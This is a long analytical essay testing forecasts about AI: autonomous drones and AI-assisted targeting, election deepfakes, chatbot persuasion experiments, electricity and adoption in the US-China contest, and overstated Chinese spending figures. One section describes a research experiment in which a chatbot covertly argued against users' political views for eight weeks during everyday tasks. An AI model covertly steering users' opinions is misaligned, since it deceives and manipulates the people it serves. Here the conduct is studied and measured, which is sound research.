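Whether autonomous weapons arrived as predicted depends heavily on the definition. Tan (2026) pointed out in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that people still don't agree on one. The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Military writers often describe degrees of autonomy by what a person still has to do.

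| Degree | What the person does | Where armed forces have used it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In the loop | Chooses or approves each target | Most drone strikes in Ukraine |
| On the loop | Watches the system and can stop it | Ships' defences against missiles, since the 1980s |
| Out of the loop | Switches the weapon on and sets its limits | Israeli drones that attack radars, since the 1990s |

Autonomous weapons, as the Pentagon defines them, existed about two decades before the letter. They attacked radars, which are easy for a machine to recognise. The signatories were worried about machines that pick out people, and there is little evidence that those have been used. United Nations investigators reported in 2021 that one side in Libya's civil war had used drones programmed to attack without a link to an operator, but they didn't establish that any drone had chosen and killed someone by itself.

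### Ukraine's drones

The war in Ukraine is the best test of the predictions about AI weapons, because both sides badly want autonomy. Ukraine is short of soldiers, and radio jamming regularly cuts the link between a drone and its pilot.

Even so, adoption started slowly. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025, concluded that true autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield, mainly because the technology wasn't good enough. Ukraine built nearly 2 million drones in 2024 and began buying about 10,000 with AI enhancements, equal to roughly 0.5 per cent of that output. Breaking Defense (2025) noted in its account of the study that most of the rest still needed a human pilot all the way to the target. In December 2024 Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv with dozens of ground robots and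 drones and no infantry, but people steered the machines remotely.

According to Trench Art, a newsletter on the war, Ukraine gave AI guidance to its short-range drones on a large scale from 2025 and to longer-range ones in 2026. The guidance takes over for the last part of the flight, so a drone can still hit its target after jamming has cut off the pilot. According to the head of Ukraine's defence AI centre, quoted in The Strategist's *The autonomous arms race in the Russia–Ukraine war* (2026), more than 200 Ukrainian companies were developing AI-enabled drones by August 2026, and the armed forces were using more than 70 AI and computer vision systems at the front. Russia has put similar guidance on several of its own drones. One Ukrainian company sells its cheapest guidance module for $150.

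The signatories were therefore right that the technology would be cheap and would spread quickly once armies wanted it. They were less accurate about the kind of weapon, because a drone with this guidance usually flies itself over the last stretch to a target a person has already picked, which the Pentagon would call semi-autonomous. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported in November that, according to activists, armed forces had used drones that strike independently in a few conflict zones but hadn't deployed them widely.

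The difference is smaller than it sounds, though, because a pilot who has chosen a target can't call the drone off once the link is gone, even if a civilian walks into view. CSIS also found that Ukrainian commanders wanted as much autonomy as possible in everything except the decision to attack. The remaining human control is therefore partly a policy, which armies can change in wartime.

The forecast about terrorists and warlords has held up least well so far. Islamic State and Mexican drug cartels have both used small armed drones, but these were mostly commercial models flown by remote control. There is no well-documented case of such a group using a drone that picks its own victims. That could change soon, since guidance modules cost $150. It is too early to judge the Kalashnikov comparison as a whole.

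### AI-assisted targeting in Gaza

The most disturbing documented use of AI in a recent war doesn't meet the letter's definition. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine published an investigation in which six Israeli intelligence officers described Lavender, a system that analysed surveillance data on Gaza's population and marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said officers often took about 20 seconds to approve a strike on a marked person, and some used that time mainly to check that the target was a man. They also said the army knew from a sample that about 10 per cent of the markings were wrong.

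The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to verify each target independently. Outsiders can't settle the dispute, since neither the system nor the approval records are public.

If the officers' account is right, though, human control had become almost meaningless. At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks, and a 10 per cent error rate would mean about 3,700 people wrongly marked. A person was in the loop for every strike, and pilots dropped ordinary bombs from ordinary aircraft. The signatories had pictured a machine replacing the soldier's judgment at the moment of attack, but in Gaza, by this account, software produced names faster than anyone could properly check them.

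The same pressure exists wherever AI shortens the time between finding a target and attacking it. Ukraine's defence AI centre says its video analysis detects a target in about 2.2 seconds and finds roughly 70 per cent of enemy equipment. People are unlikely to spend long checking each result.

### The rules in 2026

Governments have not adopted the ban. The UN talks in Geneva are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus, so one country can block a treaty. On 21 November 2026 the members agreed only to "elaborate" an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, and postponed deciding whether it would be binding, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States wanted voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war were enough. Campaigners counted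 98 states that supported binding rules or were open to negotiating them. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted treaty negotiations to start by the end of 2026.

Washington is reorganising its forces around autonomous weapons. In *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*, Peniston (2026) reported in September that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth planned a new command for them, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command. About two months later, officials set deadlines for the work, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. By then, according to the US, Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but nobody has said what counts as involvement, so an officer who spends 20 seconds on a decision could qualify.

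The letter's conditional forecast of an arms race has largely held up between Russia and Ukraine, although the war did more to cause that race than any one power's decision to push ahead. The case for a ban is harder to assess because governments never tried one. The signatories pointed to the treaties on chemical and biological weapons, but a chemical shell is physically different from an ordinary one, while an autonomous drone and a remotely piloted one may differ only in their software, which inspectors would find very hard to check. Supporters of a treaty can answer that it could govern how armies use the weapons, as much of the law of war already does.

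### The election year

About half the world's adults lived in countries that voted in 2024. That January, the World Economic Forum published its *Global Risks Report*, which drew on a survey of about 1,500 experts. They ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years, ahead of extreme weather and war. Reporters and politicians often cited the ranking as a forecast that deepfakes would decide elections.

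The Forum's warning was more careful than the popular claim that foreign deepfakes would swing the 2024 elections. It said that foreign and domestic actors would use false information to widen political divisions, and that this might undermine the legitimacy of newly elected governments. A ranking of worries is also too vague to test as a forecast, but the popular claim is much easier to check.

People had some reason to worry about AI propaganda. Two days before Slovakia's election in September 2023, a fake recording spread in which the leader of a liberal party appeared to discuss rigging the vote. The party lost, but it had trailed the winner in most polls for months, and nobody has shown that the recording changed the outcome. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire got phone calls in which a fake Joe Biden told them not to vote in the primary. An American political consultant had arranged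 the calls, and Biden won easily.

### Counting the deepfakes

Researchers who counted cases of AI propaganda found far fewer than people had feared. Britain's Alan Turing Institute found 16 viral AI fakes or pieces of AI disinformation during the country's 2024 general election and 11 during the European and French elections combined, with no evidence that they had changed any result. Meta said AI content made up less than 1 per cent of the misinformation about elections, politics and social issues that its fact-checkers rated during that year's major elections, though fact-checkers can only rate what they notice.

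Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University studied 78 uses of AI in elections that *Wired* magazine had collected. Half were not meant to deceive anyone. Journalists in Venezuela, for example, used AI presenters to protect themselves from arrest. Most of the deceptive content would have been cheap to make without AI. In October 2024, for example, a Russian group released a staged video of a man destroying mail-in ballots in Pennsylvania, which needed only an actor and some fake ballots.

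A count of viral fakes can't prove they had no effect, since a single clip might matter in a close race. But the forecast would be correct only if fakes had large effects in many countries, and several separate searches found no such effects.

Romania had the most serious case of the year. In December 2024 its constitutional court annulled the first round of the presidential election after intelligence agencies described a coordinated TikTok campaign for the surprise winner, Călin Georgescu. The campaign relied on networks of accounts and paid influencers, with little use of deepfakes. Investigative journalists later traced some of the money to a Romanian party. Nobody knows how many votes the campaign changed, but suspicion of interference was enough to cancel the result. The Forum's warning about legitimacy was therefore more accurate than the popular forecast.

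### What the propagandists did with AI

Foreign governments did use AI for propaganda, mostly to do familiar work faster. On 8 October 2026 OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian campaigns that combined ChatGPT with older methods, as The Record reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The Russians had set up a front research centre in Latin America, staffed by local people who apparently didn't know who they worked for, and used ChatGPT to forge "leaked" documents. Some of the claims spread far enough that officials had to deny them. The Iranians invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets ran or reprinted nearly 100 articles under those names. The Iranians' AI-written comments on social media seem to have attracted little attention.

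The more successful parts of both campaigns depended on things AI didn't supply, such as a real office with employees or an editor willing to print an article. OpenAI can see only how people use its own products, so its count wouldn't include campaigns that ran open-weight models on their own computers.

### Better than a champion debater

While deepfakes were falling short of forecasts, experimenters found that AI could persuade people in conversation. In one set of American trials, a chat of about six minutes moved voters' support for a candidate by nearly four points on a 100-point scale, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* and found the models more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

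The strongest evidence comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI without being told which, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics, done paid research and could earn up to £1,000 in prizes. The debaters shifted ratings by 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral subject did. The AI shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did.

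Most of the AI's advantage came from speed. The debaters wrote 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds on each, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over debaters who had trained against it vanished. Conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive, and accurate claims worked about as well as inaccurate ones.

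In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a company that had raised money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

However, when Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had shrunk to almost nothing.

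### Eight weeks of hints

An experiment like this guarantees that the conversation takes place. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when the conversation might never happen, in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and had one openly persuasive conversation after the eight weeks.

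The eight weeks moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single conversation moved them by 0.36. On a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, the eight weeks would shift votes by about 1 percentage point and the single conversation by about 21. The margin of error on the 1-point shift runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the eight weeks could have no effect on votes.

Political scientists divide persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, argued that comparisons between chatbots and ordinary campaigning have to count both. The experiment shows how much each step matters, because

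average effect = share of people reached × effect on those reached

The covert chatbot increased the share of people who heard its argument by 51 percentage points. Its average effect was 0.034, which implies an effect of about 0.067 on the people it reached (0.034 / 0.51). If the hints had worked as well as an open conversation, which had an effect of 0.36, the average effect would have been about 0.18 (0.51 × 0.36). So low reach roughly halved the effect, and the weakness of the hints cut it by a further factor of five. The hints had a median length of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat, and users who heard more of them were no more persuaded.

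The argument would probably reach a smaller share of people in an election than in the study. Velez and colleagues paid people to use the chatbot and added features to bring up economic topics, yet 40 per cent of the covert group never encountered the argument. They cite Anthropic's figure that about 0.51 per cent of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 were about elections or voting.

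AI persuasion therefore has less effect in elections than in the laboratory, mostly because few voters pay attention to it. Suppose a campaign got 2 per cent of voters into a full conversation and moved each of them by 12.9 points, as in Hackenburg's experiments. The average voter would move by about a quarter of a point, or about 0.04 points if the conversations took place many months before polling day. Unlike participants in an experiment, real voters also hear from the other side. Deepfakes had even less effect because they are brief, can't answer objections, and often reach people who already dislike the target.

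A company that tried to push opinion harder would also risk driving users away. Even with a restrained chatbot, users in the covert group were somewhat more likely to think it biased and less willing to keep using it. Outside testers could detect such an effort by asking the chatbot the same questions over time.

These results don't show that AI persuasion is harmless. Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions, while a company could train a model specifically to persuade. Even a one-point shift would have reversed some very close elections. It is too early to judge whether AI can change minds on a large scale, and the main figure to track is how many people choose to discuss politics with a chatbot.

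## Are electricity and wide adoption the new decisive advantages?

Since 2024, people have claimed that electricity and widespread use of AI are decisive advantages, as Kai-Fu Lee once claimed about data. Neither has proved decisive so far. China adds about ten times as much generating capacity a year as the United States, but its AI developers are short of chips, not power. Whether China uses AI more widely than the United States depends on what you count. A related claim, that whoever supplies the developing world's AI will set its terms, relies heavily on download figures, which don't measure dependence.

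### The "electron gap"

Lee called data the new oil in 2018, and in 2025 OpenAI wrote that "electrons are the new oil". In an October 2025 letter to the White House science office, Lehane (2025), the company's head of global affairs, wrote that China had added 429 gigawatts (GW) of generating capacity in 2024 and the United States only 51. Lehane warned that this "electron gap" threatened the American lead in AI, and asked for a national target of adding 100 GW a year. Lehane also asked for faster permits and wider tax credits, which would help OpenAI build data centres. CSIS has less to gain but is also worried. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, which it published, starts from the premise that electricity limits American compute more than anything else does.

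The gap is real, and it grew in 2025. The later figures below come from The Star's *China added record wind and solar power in 2025, data shows* (2026), Yicai's *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦 同比增长10.9%* (2026) and the US government's energy statistics agency, EIA (2026). The demand forecasts come from the International Energy Agency's (IEA) *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth* and *Energy demand from AI*.

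| | China | United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capacity added in 2025 | 543 GW | 53 GW |
| Latest figure | About 410 GW in the year to October 2026 | 86 GW planned for 2026 |
| Growth in all electricity demand, 2025 to 2030 | About 2,600 TWh | Over 420 TWh |
| Growth in data-centre demand, 2024 to 2030 | About 175 TWh | About 240 TWh |

Gigawatts measure how much power a plant can produce at one moment, and terawatt-hours (TWh) measure the energy it delivers over time. Plants with the same capacity can deliver very different amounts of energy, since solar panels, for example, produce nothing at night. Chinese plants ran for an average of 3,119 of the year's 8,760 hours in 2025, 312 fewer than in 2024, according to Xinhua (2026). China's capacity grew 10.9 per cent in the year to the end of October 2026, but its larger generators produced only 1.8 per cent more electricity in the first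 ten months of 2026 than in the same months of 2025.

China is also adding power mainly to supply factories, electric cars and air conditioning. On the IEA's figures, data centres account for only about 7 per cent of the growth in its electricity demand, compared with about half in the United States. The best argument for the claim is that China could therefore double its data centres without straining its grid, while America couldn't. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, said in November 2025 that the company might have chips in stock that it couldn't plug in.

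The United States can probably add enough generation to meet its growing demand for electricity. Developers plan to build 43.4 GW of solar and about 12 GW of wind in 2026. If the solar plants average 25 per cent of full output and the wind farms 35 per cent, which is typical for America, they will produce about 130 TWh a year. The IEA expects American demand to grow by about 84 TWh a year. This comparison does not account for old plants that close or power lines not yet built.

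The IEA's forecast could also be much too low. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, calculates that American AI data centres could need 100 GW by 2030 if current trends continue. Over a full year they would use 876 TWh, twice the growth in electricity use that the IEA expects from the whole economy. Ostrovsky still thinks the United States will probably keep up, mainly because power is cheap compared with chips. An AI chip that draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling, uses about $1,050 of electricity a year at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour. The chip costs about $30,000, so a company that buys one can afford to pay double for power. xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days. Ostrovsky also notes that the grid could free up 76 GW if data centres cut their yearly consumption by 0.25 per cent, at the hours of highest demand.

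Power isn't clearly cheaper in China either. In 2025, heavy industry in the European Union paid more than twice the American price for electricity and nearly 50 per cent more than the Chinese price, according to Axios' *Data centers dominate rising U.S. power demand growth* (2026). American heavy industry therefore paid at least a quarter less than Chinese heavy industry. Huawei's systems need more than twice as much energy as Nvidia's for the same computing. The newsletter ruima cites an estimate that, as a result, electricity for each calculation costs about 40 per cent more in China, even assuming cheaper Chinese power.

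China can't turn its spare electricity into AI without more chips. Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips this year. Even at 2 kilowatts each, they would draw 3 GW, about half a per cent of the capacity China added in 2025. A country's usable compute is limited by whichever is scarcer, chips or power, and in China chips are far scarcer. In the United States, the limit may shift from chips to electricity by about 2028, according to a model summarised in AI World's *From the chip to the grid* (2026).

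### Ding's theory of how technology shifts power

The claim about adoption has a better theory behind it, which Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, set out in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). Ding argued that the country that gains the most from a general-purpose technology, one that keeps improving and is useful in almost every industry, is the one that spreads it furthest. Most of the benefits of technologies such as electricity and computers arrive decades after the invention, once ordinary firms have reorganised their work around them, and by then several countries have the technology. Many historians and strategists had instead assumed that a country rises by inventing the key technology of its time and dominating the new industry that grows out of it. Ding thought that spreading a technology mainly required a large supply of competent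 engineers, along with schools and professional bodies that connect them to industry, and that a few brilliant scientists mattered less.

People usually credit cotton mills for Britain's rise in the first industrial revolution. Ding gave more weight to iron machinery, which spread through many trades because Britain had so many mechanics who could build and repair it. France had more famous engineering schools, but they trained only a small elite.

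Germany is the most useful case for thinking about AI. Before 1914 it dominated synthetic dyes, the most scientific new industry, and had some of the best universities in the world. Yet the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy. America was behind in science but ahead in using machine tools and interchangeable parts, and its colleges trained many mechanical engineers. Similarly, in the 1980s Japan led in memory chips and consumer electronics, and many people expected it to overtake America. It never did, and computers spread more widely through the American economy.

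These cases are good evidence that leading in a glamorous industry isn't enough, but weaker evidence that adoption decides the outcome. There are only three of them, and the United States in 1900 also had a huge home market, cheap raw materials and millions of immigrants. Ding's theory also assumes that rivals can get the invention. That was true of machine tools and has mostly been true of AI so far, but it would stop being true if a company kept its best models to itself and used them to build better ones. AI might also do the work of the engineers Ding thinks a country needs. The gains in his cases took decades to appear, so figures from 2026 can't show who has won.

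Ding's work is less favourable to China than some of the arguments that cite it. In *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, Klaassen and McDonald (2026) draw on Ding's work to argue that deploying AI widely matters more than building slightly better models, and they think China may already be "years ahead" at deployment. But in a 2023 article, Ding found that China had a "diffusion deficit", meaning it was much better at producing new technology than at spreading it. That research mostly predates chatbots, so the deficit may have shrunk.

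### Who uses AI more?

Estimates of how many people use AI vary widely. China's official internet research centre counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, or 36.5 per cent of the population. Microsoft estimated from data on its own products that about 15 per cent of working-age people in China and 26 per cent in the United States used AI in the first half of that year. Microsoft probably misses many people who use Chinese apps on their phones, while the Chinese survey counts people who rarely use AI along with those who use it all day.

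Surveys of firms are just as hard to compare. The US Census Bureau's estimate of the share of American firms using AI rose from about 10 to about 17 per cent in late 2025, largely because the bureau began asking about AI use in any business function, rather than in "producing goods or services". Klaassen and McDonald put the share at 40 per cent for American and European firms. A 2024 survey by the software company SAS found that 83 per cent of Chinese organisations used generative AI, against 65 per cent of American ones, but its respondents were managers at large organisations. Nobody has asked a representative sample of firms in both countries the same question.

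China installed 54 per cent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, and the United States about 6 per cent. But a country with more factories needs more robots, so economists also use robot density, the number of robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers. Klaassen and McDonald write that China has passed Germany and Japan on this measure, while the consulting firm BCG (2026) puts China at half the American level.

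Most of the disagreement probably comes from different counts of China's factory workers. The International Federation of Robotics reported 470 robots per 10,000 factory workers in China for 2023, which implies only about 37 million workers. Klaassen and McDonald themselves say China has 105 million. With that many workers and about 2 million robots, China has about 190 robots per 10,000 workers, compared with about 300 in the United States. BCG expects China to overtake the United States by 2030.

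BCG also projected that China, with about 17 per cent of the world's people, would process over half of its tokens in the second quarter of 2026. Cheap models encourage people to use more tokens. BCG gives a price of $1.71 per million tokens for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and $11.25 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If China used half the world's tokens at the Kimi price and everyone else paid the GPT-5.5 price, China would account for about 13 per cent of the spending. The real figure is likely to be higher, because many people outside China use cheap models too, but a country's share of tokens can be much larger than its share of spending.

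Some of the most striking examples of Chinese adoption are also weaker than they look. Klaassen and McDonald describe Tsinghua University's Agent Hospital as a place where virtual doctors treat thousands of patients a day with 93 per cent accuracy. In the original 2024 research, the patients were simulated too, and the 93 per cent was a score on a set of medical exam questions. China may well be using AI more widely in factories and ports, but the evidence falls far short of showing that it is "years ahead".

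### Supplying everyone else

According to JPMorganChase, part of China's bet is that being the preferred supplier of infrastructure across much of the developing world will give it political leverage and influence over standards. People said the same about Huawei's phone networks, and now they say it about AI models.

Chinese open-weight models are popular. Alibaba's Qwen models had passed 700 million downloads by spring 2026, and developers had made more than 180,000 modified versions, according to Graylin. BCG reports that total downloads of Chinese open models overtook those of American ones in late 2025. On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, four of the six most-used models in April 2026 were Chinese.

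Download counts don't show how many people use a model, though. One developer may download the same model dozens of times as automated systems set up new servers, while another may download it once and serve a million people. OpenRouter measures actual use, but it leaves out customers who buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, who make up most of those companies' business. Neither figure shows how much of the use is in poorer countries. Asia Times mentions that Airbnb, an American company, relies on Qwen for customer service.

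Downloads are an even worse measure of dependence. A ministry in Kenya that has downloaded Qwen can keep running it if Alibaba goes bankrupt or Beijing objects, whereas a phone network needs spare parts and engineers from its maker. The model may carry some of Beijing's censorship, but users can change that, as the American company Perplexity did in 2025 when it retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions that the original avoided. A better measure would be how much of a country's AI would stop working if the supplier withdrew, and how long it would take to replace.

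By that measure, closed models create more dependence. In June 2026, days after Anthropic released a public version of its Mythos model, the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign users, and Anthropic had to suspend the model for everyone. China could similarly cut off foreign customers of MiniMax, which Graylin says earns about 70 per cent of its revenue from selling access to its models abroad. Customers can usually switch to another company's model quickly, unless they also rely on the supplier's cloud and chips.

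The American government wants to sell all of these together. In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up a programme to export American AI. Groups of companies propose packages that include chips, data-centre services, models, security and applications, and the government can support them with loans and diplomacy. But the government now requires licences to ship most advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil, which makes American packages harder to sell and riskier to rely on. Graylin suggests that American companies should instead release open models as good as China's. *Asia Times* argues that most Asian countries don't want to choose a side, and would do best to run both American and Chinese systems. BCG thinks this will get harder as the two countries' chips and software become less compatible.

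### What would prove these claims wrong?

| Claim | Fact | Date or size | Explanation | Advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China's electricity will decide the contest | Held up: China adds far more capacity | Too vague: no date for America losing its lead | Partly held up: power delays some American sites, but chips limit China | America needs more power, but the 100 GW target doesn't follow from China's total |
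| The country that uses AI most widely will win | Partly held up: more new robots, no clear lead in firms | Too vague: "years ahead" of what? | Partly held up for past technologies; too early to judge for AI | Encouraging wider use makes sense whoever leads |
| Whoever supplies the developing world sets its terms | Partly held up: China leads in downloads | Too vague: no date or share | Too early to judge | Open models might do as much as export packages |

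The electricity claim repeats the mistake people made about data, treating an input that is currently scarce for some companies as the one that decides everything. Compute could also stop looking decisive if chips become plentiful. The adoption claim is better, because wide use results from having many things at once, including cheap models, skilled workers and willing customers. But adoption isn't an alternative to invention, because it is always "adoption of something", as *Asia Times* puts it, and someone still has to invent that thing.

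Each claim needs a date by which it could fail. Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025) estimated that American AI would need at least 50 GW by 2028. If American data centres have that much power at the end of 2028, and American companies still have several times as much compute as Chinese ones, the electricity claim will have failed. The claim will look much stronger if American chips are idle for lack of power by then while China has enough chips to use its power.

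If the claim about supplying the developing world is right, there should be at least one documented case by the end of 2030 of a government changing a policy because its AI supplier threatened to cut it off. Quiet pressure might never become public, so a good test would also check whether countries that rely on one supplier have moved closer to the positions of the supplier's home government since they started buying.

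Testing the claim about adoption will take longer, perhaps until 2035, and will require a survey that asks firms in both countries the same questions. If one country has clearly used AI in more industries for several years and its growth in output per hour still hasn't improved relative to the other country's, then wide use was not the advantage people said it was.

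## Why do weak claims last, and how good are expert forecasts?

Critics challenged the slogan "data is the new oil" within about two years, and American lawyers had corrected the story of China's citizen score before George Soros repeated it. Politicians and executives kept using both. Weak claims last because people remember a vivid comparison or a large number better than its correction, and because many who repeat it have something to gain. Expert forecasts help only partly. Experts predicting political events several years ahead have done about as well as chance, and most forecasters have recently underestimated AI.

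A good comparison is short, while its correction is usually long and dull. People can also draw a conclusion from a comparison without showing that the two cases are alike. For example, calling DeepSeek's R1 a Sputnik suggests that America should respond with a crash programme, as it did after the first Sputnik.

### How a sales target became a budget

The belief that China's government planned to spend $150 billion on AI comes from mistaking a target for the industry's output for a government budget. The 2017 plan set a target of 1 trillion yuan for China's core AI industry in 2030, which *China's AI plan lays foundation for long-term strength* converts to $151 billion. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Deciphering China's AI Dream* makes clear that the plan's targets are for gross output, roughly the value of everything the industry produces in a year. Customers pay for most of that output,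 for example when a shop buys a camera.

The mistake appeared within a day or so of the plan's release. In *China thinks it can build better AI than Google*, an article for the news site Mashable, Pachal (2017) wrote that China was "willing to bet $150 billion", under a headline about "spending tons of money". The next paragraph correctly described a $150 billion industry.

In April 2018 Brookings quoted the target correctly but cited it as evidence that China was "putting substantial resources into AI". Brookings complained that the US government invested only $1.1 billion in unclassified AI technology, "far lower" than China, but gave no figure for China. It asked for more federal money. Brookings disclosed that Amazon had supported the work and that one of the two authors was a director of an AI company.

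Beijing had never given a clear figure for its total investment in AI, as The Star's *China may be spending far less on AI research than previously thought* (2019) pointed out, so the number filled a gap. Many people also assumed that Beijing would spend whatever its plan required. MERICS's *China's next five-year bet* describes the more recent targets for AI use as signals that show officials and companies where to direct their efforts, and this description fits the 2017 plan too.

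### What Beijing was spending

Acharya and Arnold (2019), in *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, made the first careful public estimate of this spending for CSET. China's finance ministry publishes its research spending but doesn't say how much goes to AI. They used descriptions of research projects to work out what share seemed to involve AI, then applied that share to the ministry's totals for 2018. In one set of 594 proposed projects, 22 counted as AI on a strict definition and 85 on a generous one.

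| Public research, 2018 | Total | Share assumed to be AI | AI spending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Civilian, basic | 64.9 billion yuan | 1 to 3 per cent | 0.65 to 2 billion yuan |
| Civilian, applied and development | 371.8 billion yuan | 3 to 10 per cent | 11 to 37 billion yuan |
| Military | At most about 185 billion yuan | 1 to 10 per cent | 1.8 to 19 billion yuan |
| All | | | 13.5 to 57.5 billion yuan ($2.0 to 8.4 billion) |

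The military row is close to guesswork because it assumes that China's armed forces spend the same share on AI as its civilian agencies do. Acharya and Arnold had very little confidence in the exact total and asked readers to rely only on its order of magnitude. They were much more confident that the government wasn't spending tens of billions of dollars a year. American agencies planned to spend about $5 billion on AI research in fiscal year 2020, which is well inside the range estimated for China.

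The size of the error in the $150 billion figure depends on whether people took it as a yearly budget or a total for the 13 years to 2030. As a yearly budget, it was between 18 and 75 times too high. As a 13-year total, it comes to about $11.5 billion a year, which isn't far off. On generous assumptions, Acharya and Arnold thought state-backed investment funds might have put another $2 billion to $8 billion into AI businesses in 2018, so all public support could have reached about $16 billion. The figure may have been roughly right by accident, but most people who used it seem to have meant something much larger.

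Other estimates went wrong because they counted announcements. CNAS (2019) called Chinese government spending on AI "clearly in the tens of billions of dollars" and mentioned two regional governments that had each committed 100 billion yuan, or about $14.7 billion. But Acharya and Arnold found that by late 2018 China's state investment funds had raised no more than a third of the money they had announced, and that most were meant to spend it over as long as ten years. At that rate, a 100 billion yuan commitment produces about half a billion dollars a year. Colvin, Babou and colleagues (2019), in *A Tentative Framework for Examining U.S. and Chinese Expenditures*, gave the same warning about China's announcements and added that it wasn't clear whose money it was.

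The same thing happened to a figure from VeraLinn Jamieson, an American Air Force general who estimated in 2018 that total spending on AI systems in China would reach at least $70 billion by 2020. A newspaper column then compared this with the Pentagon's $4 billion for AI research, although Jamieson hadn't mentioned research or the government. In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that China was preparing a 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) plan for data centres. According to Trivium China's *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026), officials had announced that figure 18 months earlier, as a projection of total investment over five years. That is about $59 billion a year from all investors, about an eighth of what American firms spent on AI in 2025.

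None of this shows that China spends little on AI. A later CSET study of more than 18,300 Chinese military contracts found that China's armed forces might be spending at least as much on AI as America's, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese military may have edge over US*.

### Everybody's favourite argument

Samm Sacks of New America told Transformer about an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." Research by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and his co-authors, summarised by Transformer, documents how technology companies invoked China in this way from 2017 on. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale won a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022. The day after attending Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Wang took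 out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War".

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) records that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all wrote about competition with China or a global contest when the White House asked for advice on its AI plan in 2025. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its reply and used it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. Lobbyists and advertisers also used the race to argue for a moratorium on state AI laws, according to Lawfare, which published an objection that this contest, unlike a race, has no finish line. In June 2026 two congressmen called for a law to keep American chips from China because the countries were in an "indefinite race", according to *U.S. In 'Indefinite' AI Race With China, Congressmen Say* (2026), from the Office of Senator Jim Banks. Calling the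 race indefinite avoids the objection about a finish line, and because nobody can win or lose such a race, politicians can keep using it to justify new measures.

People who want opposite policies use the same argument, that America must stay ahead of China in AI. Tarun Chhabra, who worked on technology policy in the Biden White House and then joined Anthropic, told the Senate that American leadership might depend on winning at the AI frontier. He said China meaningfully lagged only in compute, and argued for protecting that lead (Chhabra, 2025). Nvidia says America wins by selling its technology to the world. According to the Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026), in July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic executives were privately warning Washington that Chinese companies were copying their models, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang published a letter arguing that American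 leadership needed open models. Supporters of safety rules also appeal to the race. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that America can adopt such rules without losing because it has about ten times China's compute.

Those who call the race a myth also have interests. Food & Water Watch, which published *The Real “AI Race” Isn’t With China* (2026), campaigns against data centres. Transformer discloses that its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also funded some of the research organisations that shaped the Biden administration's thinking about the race.

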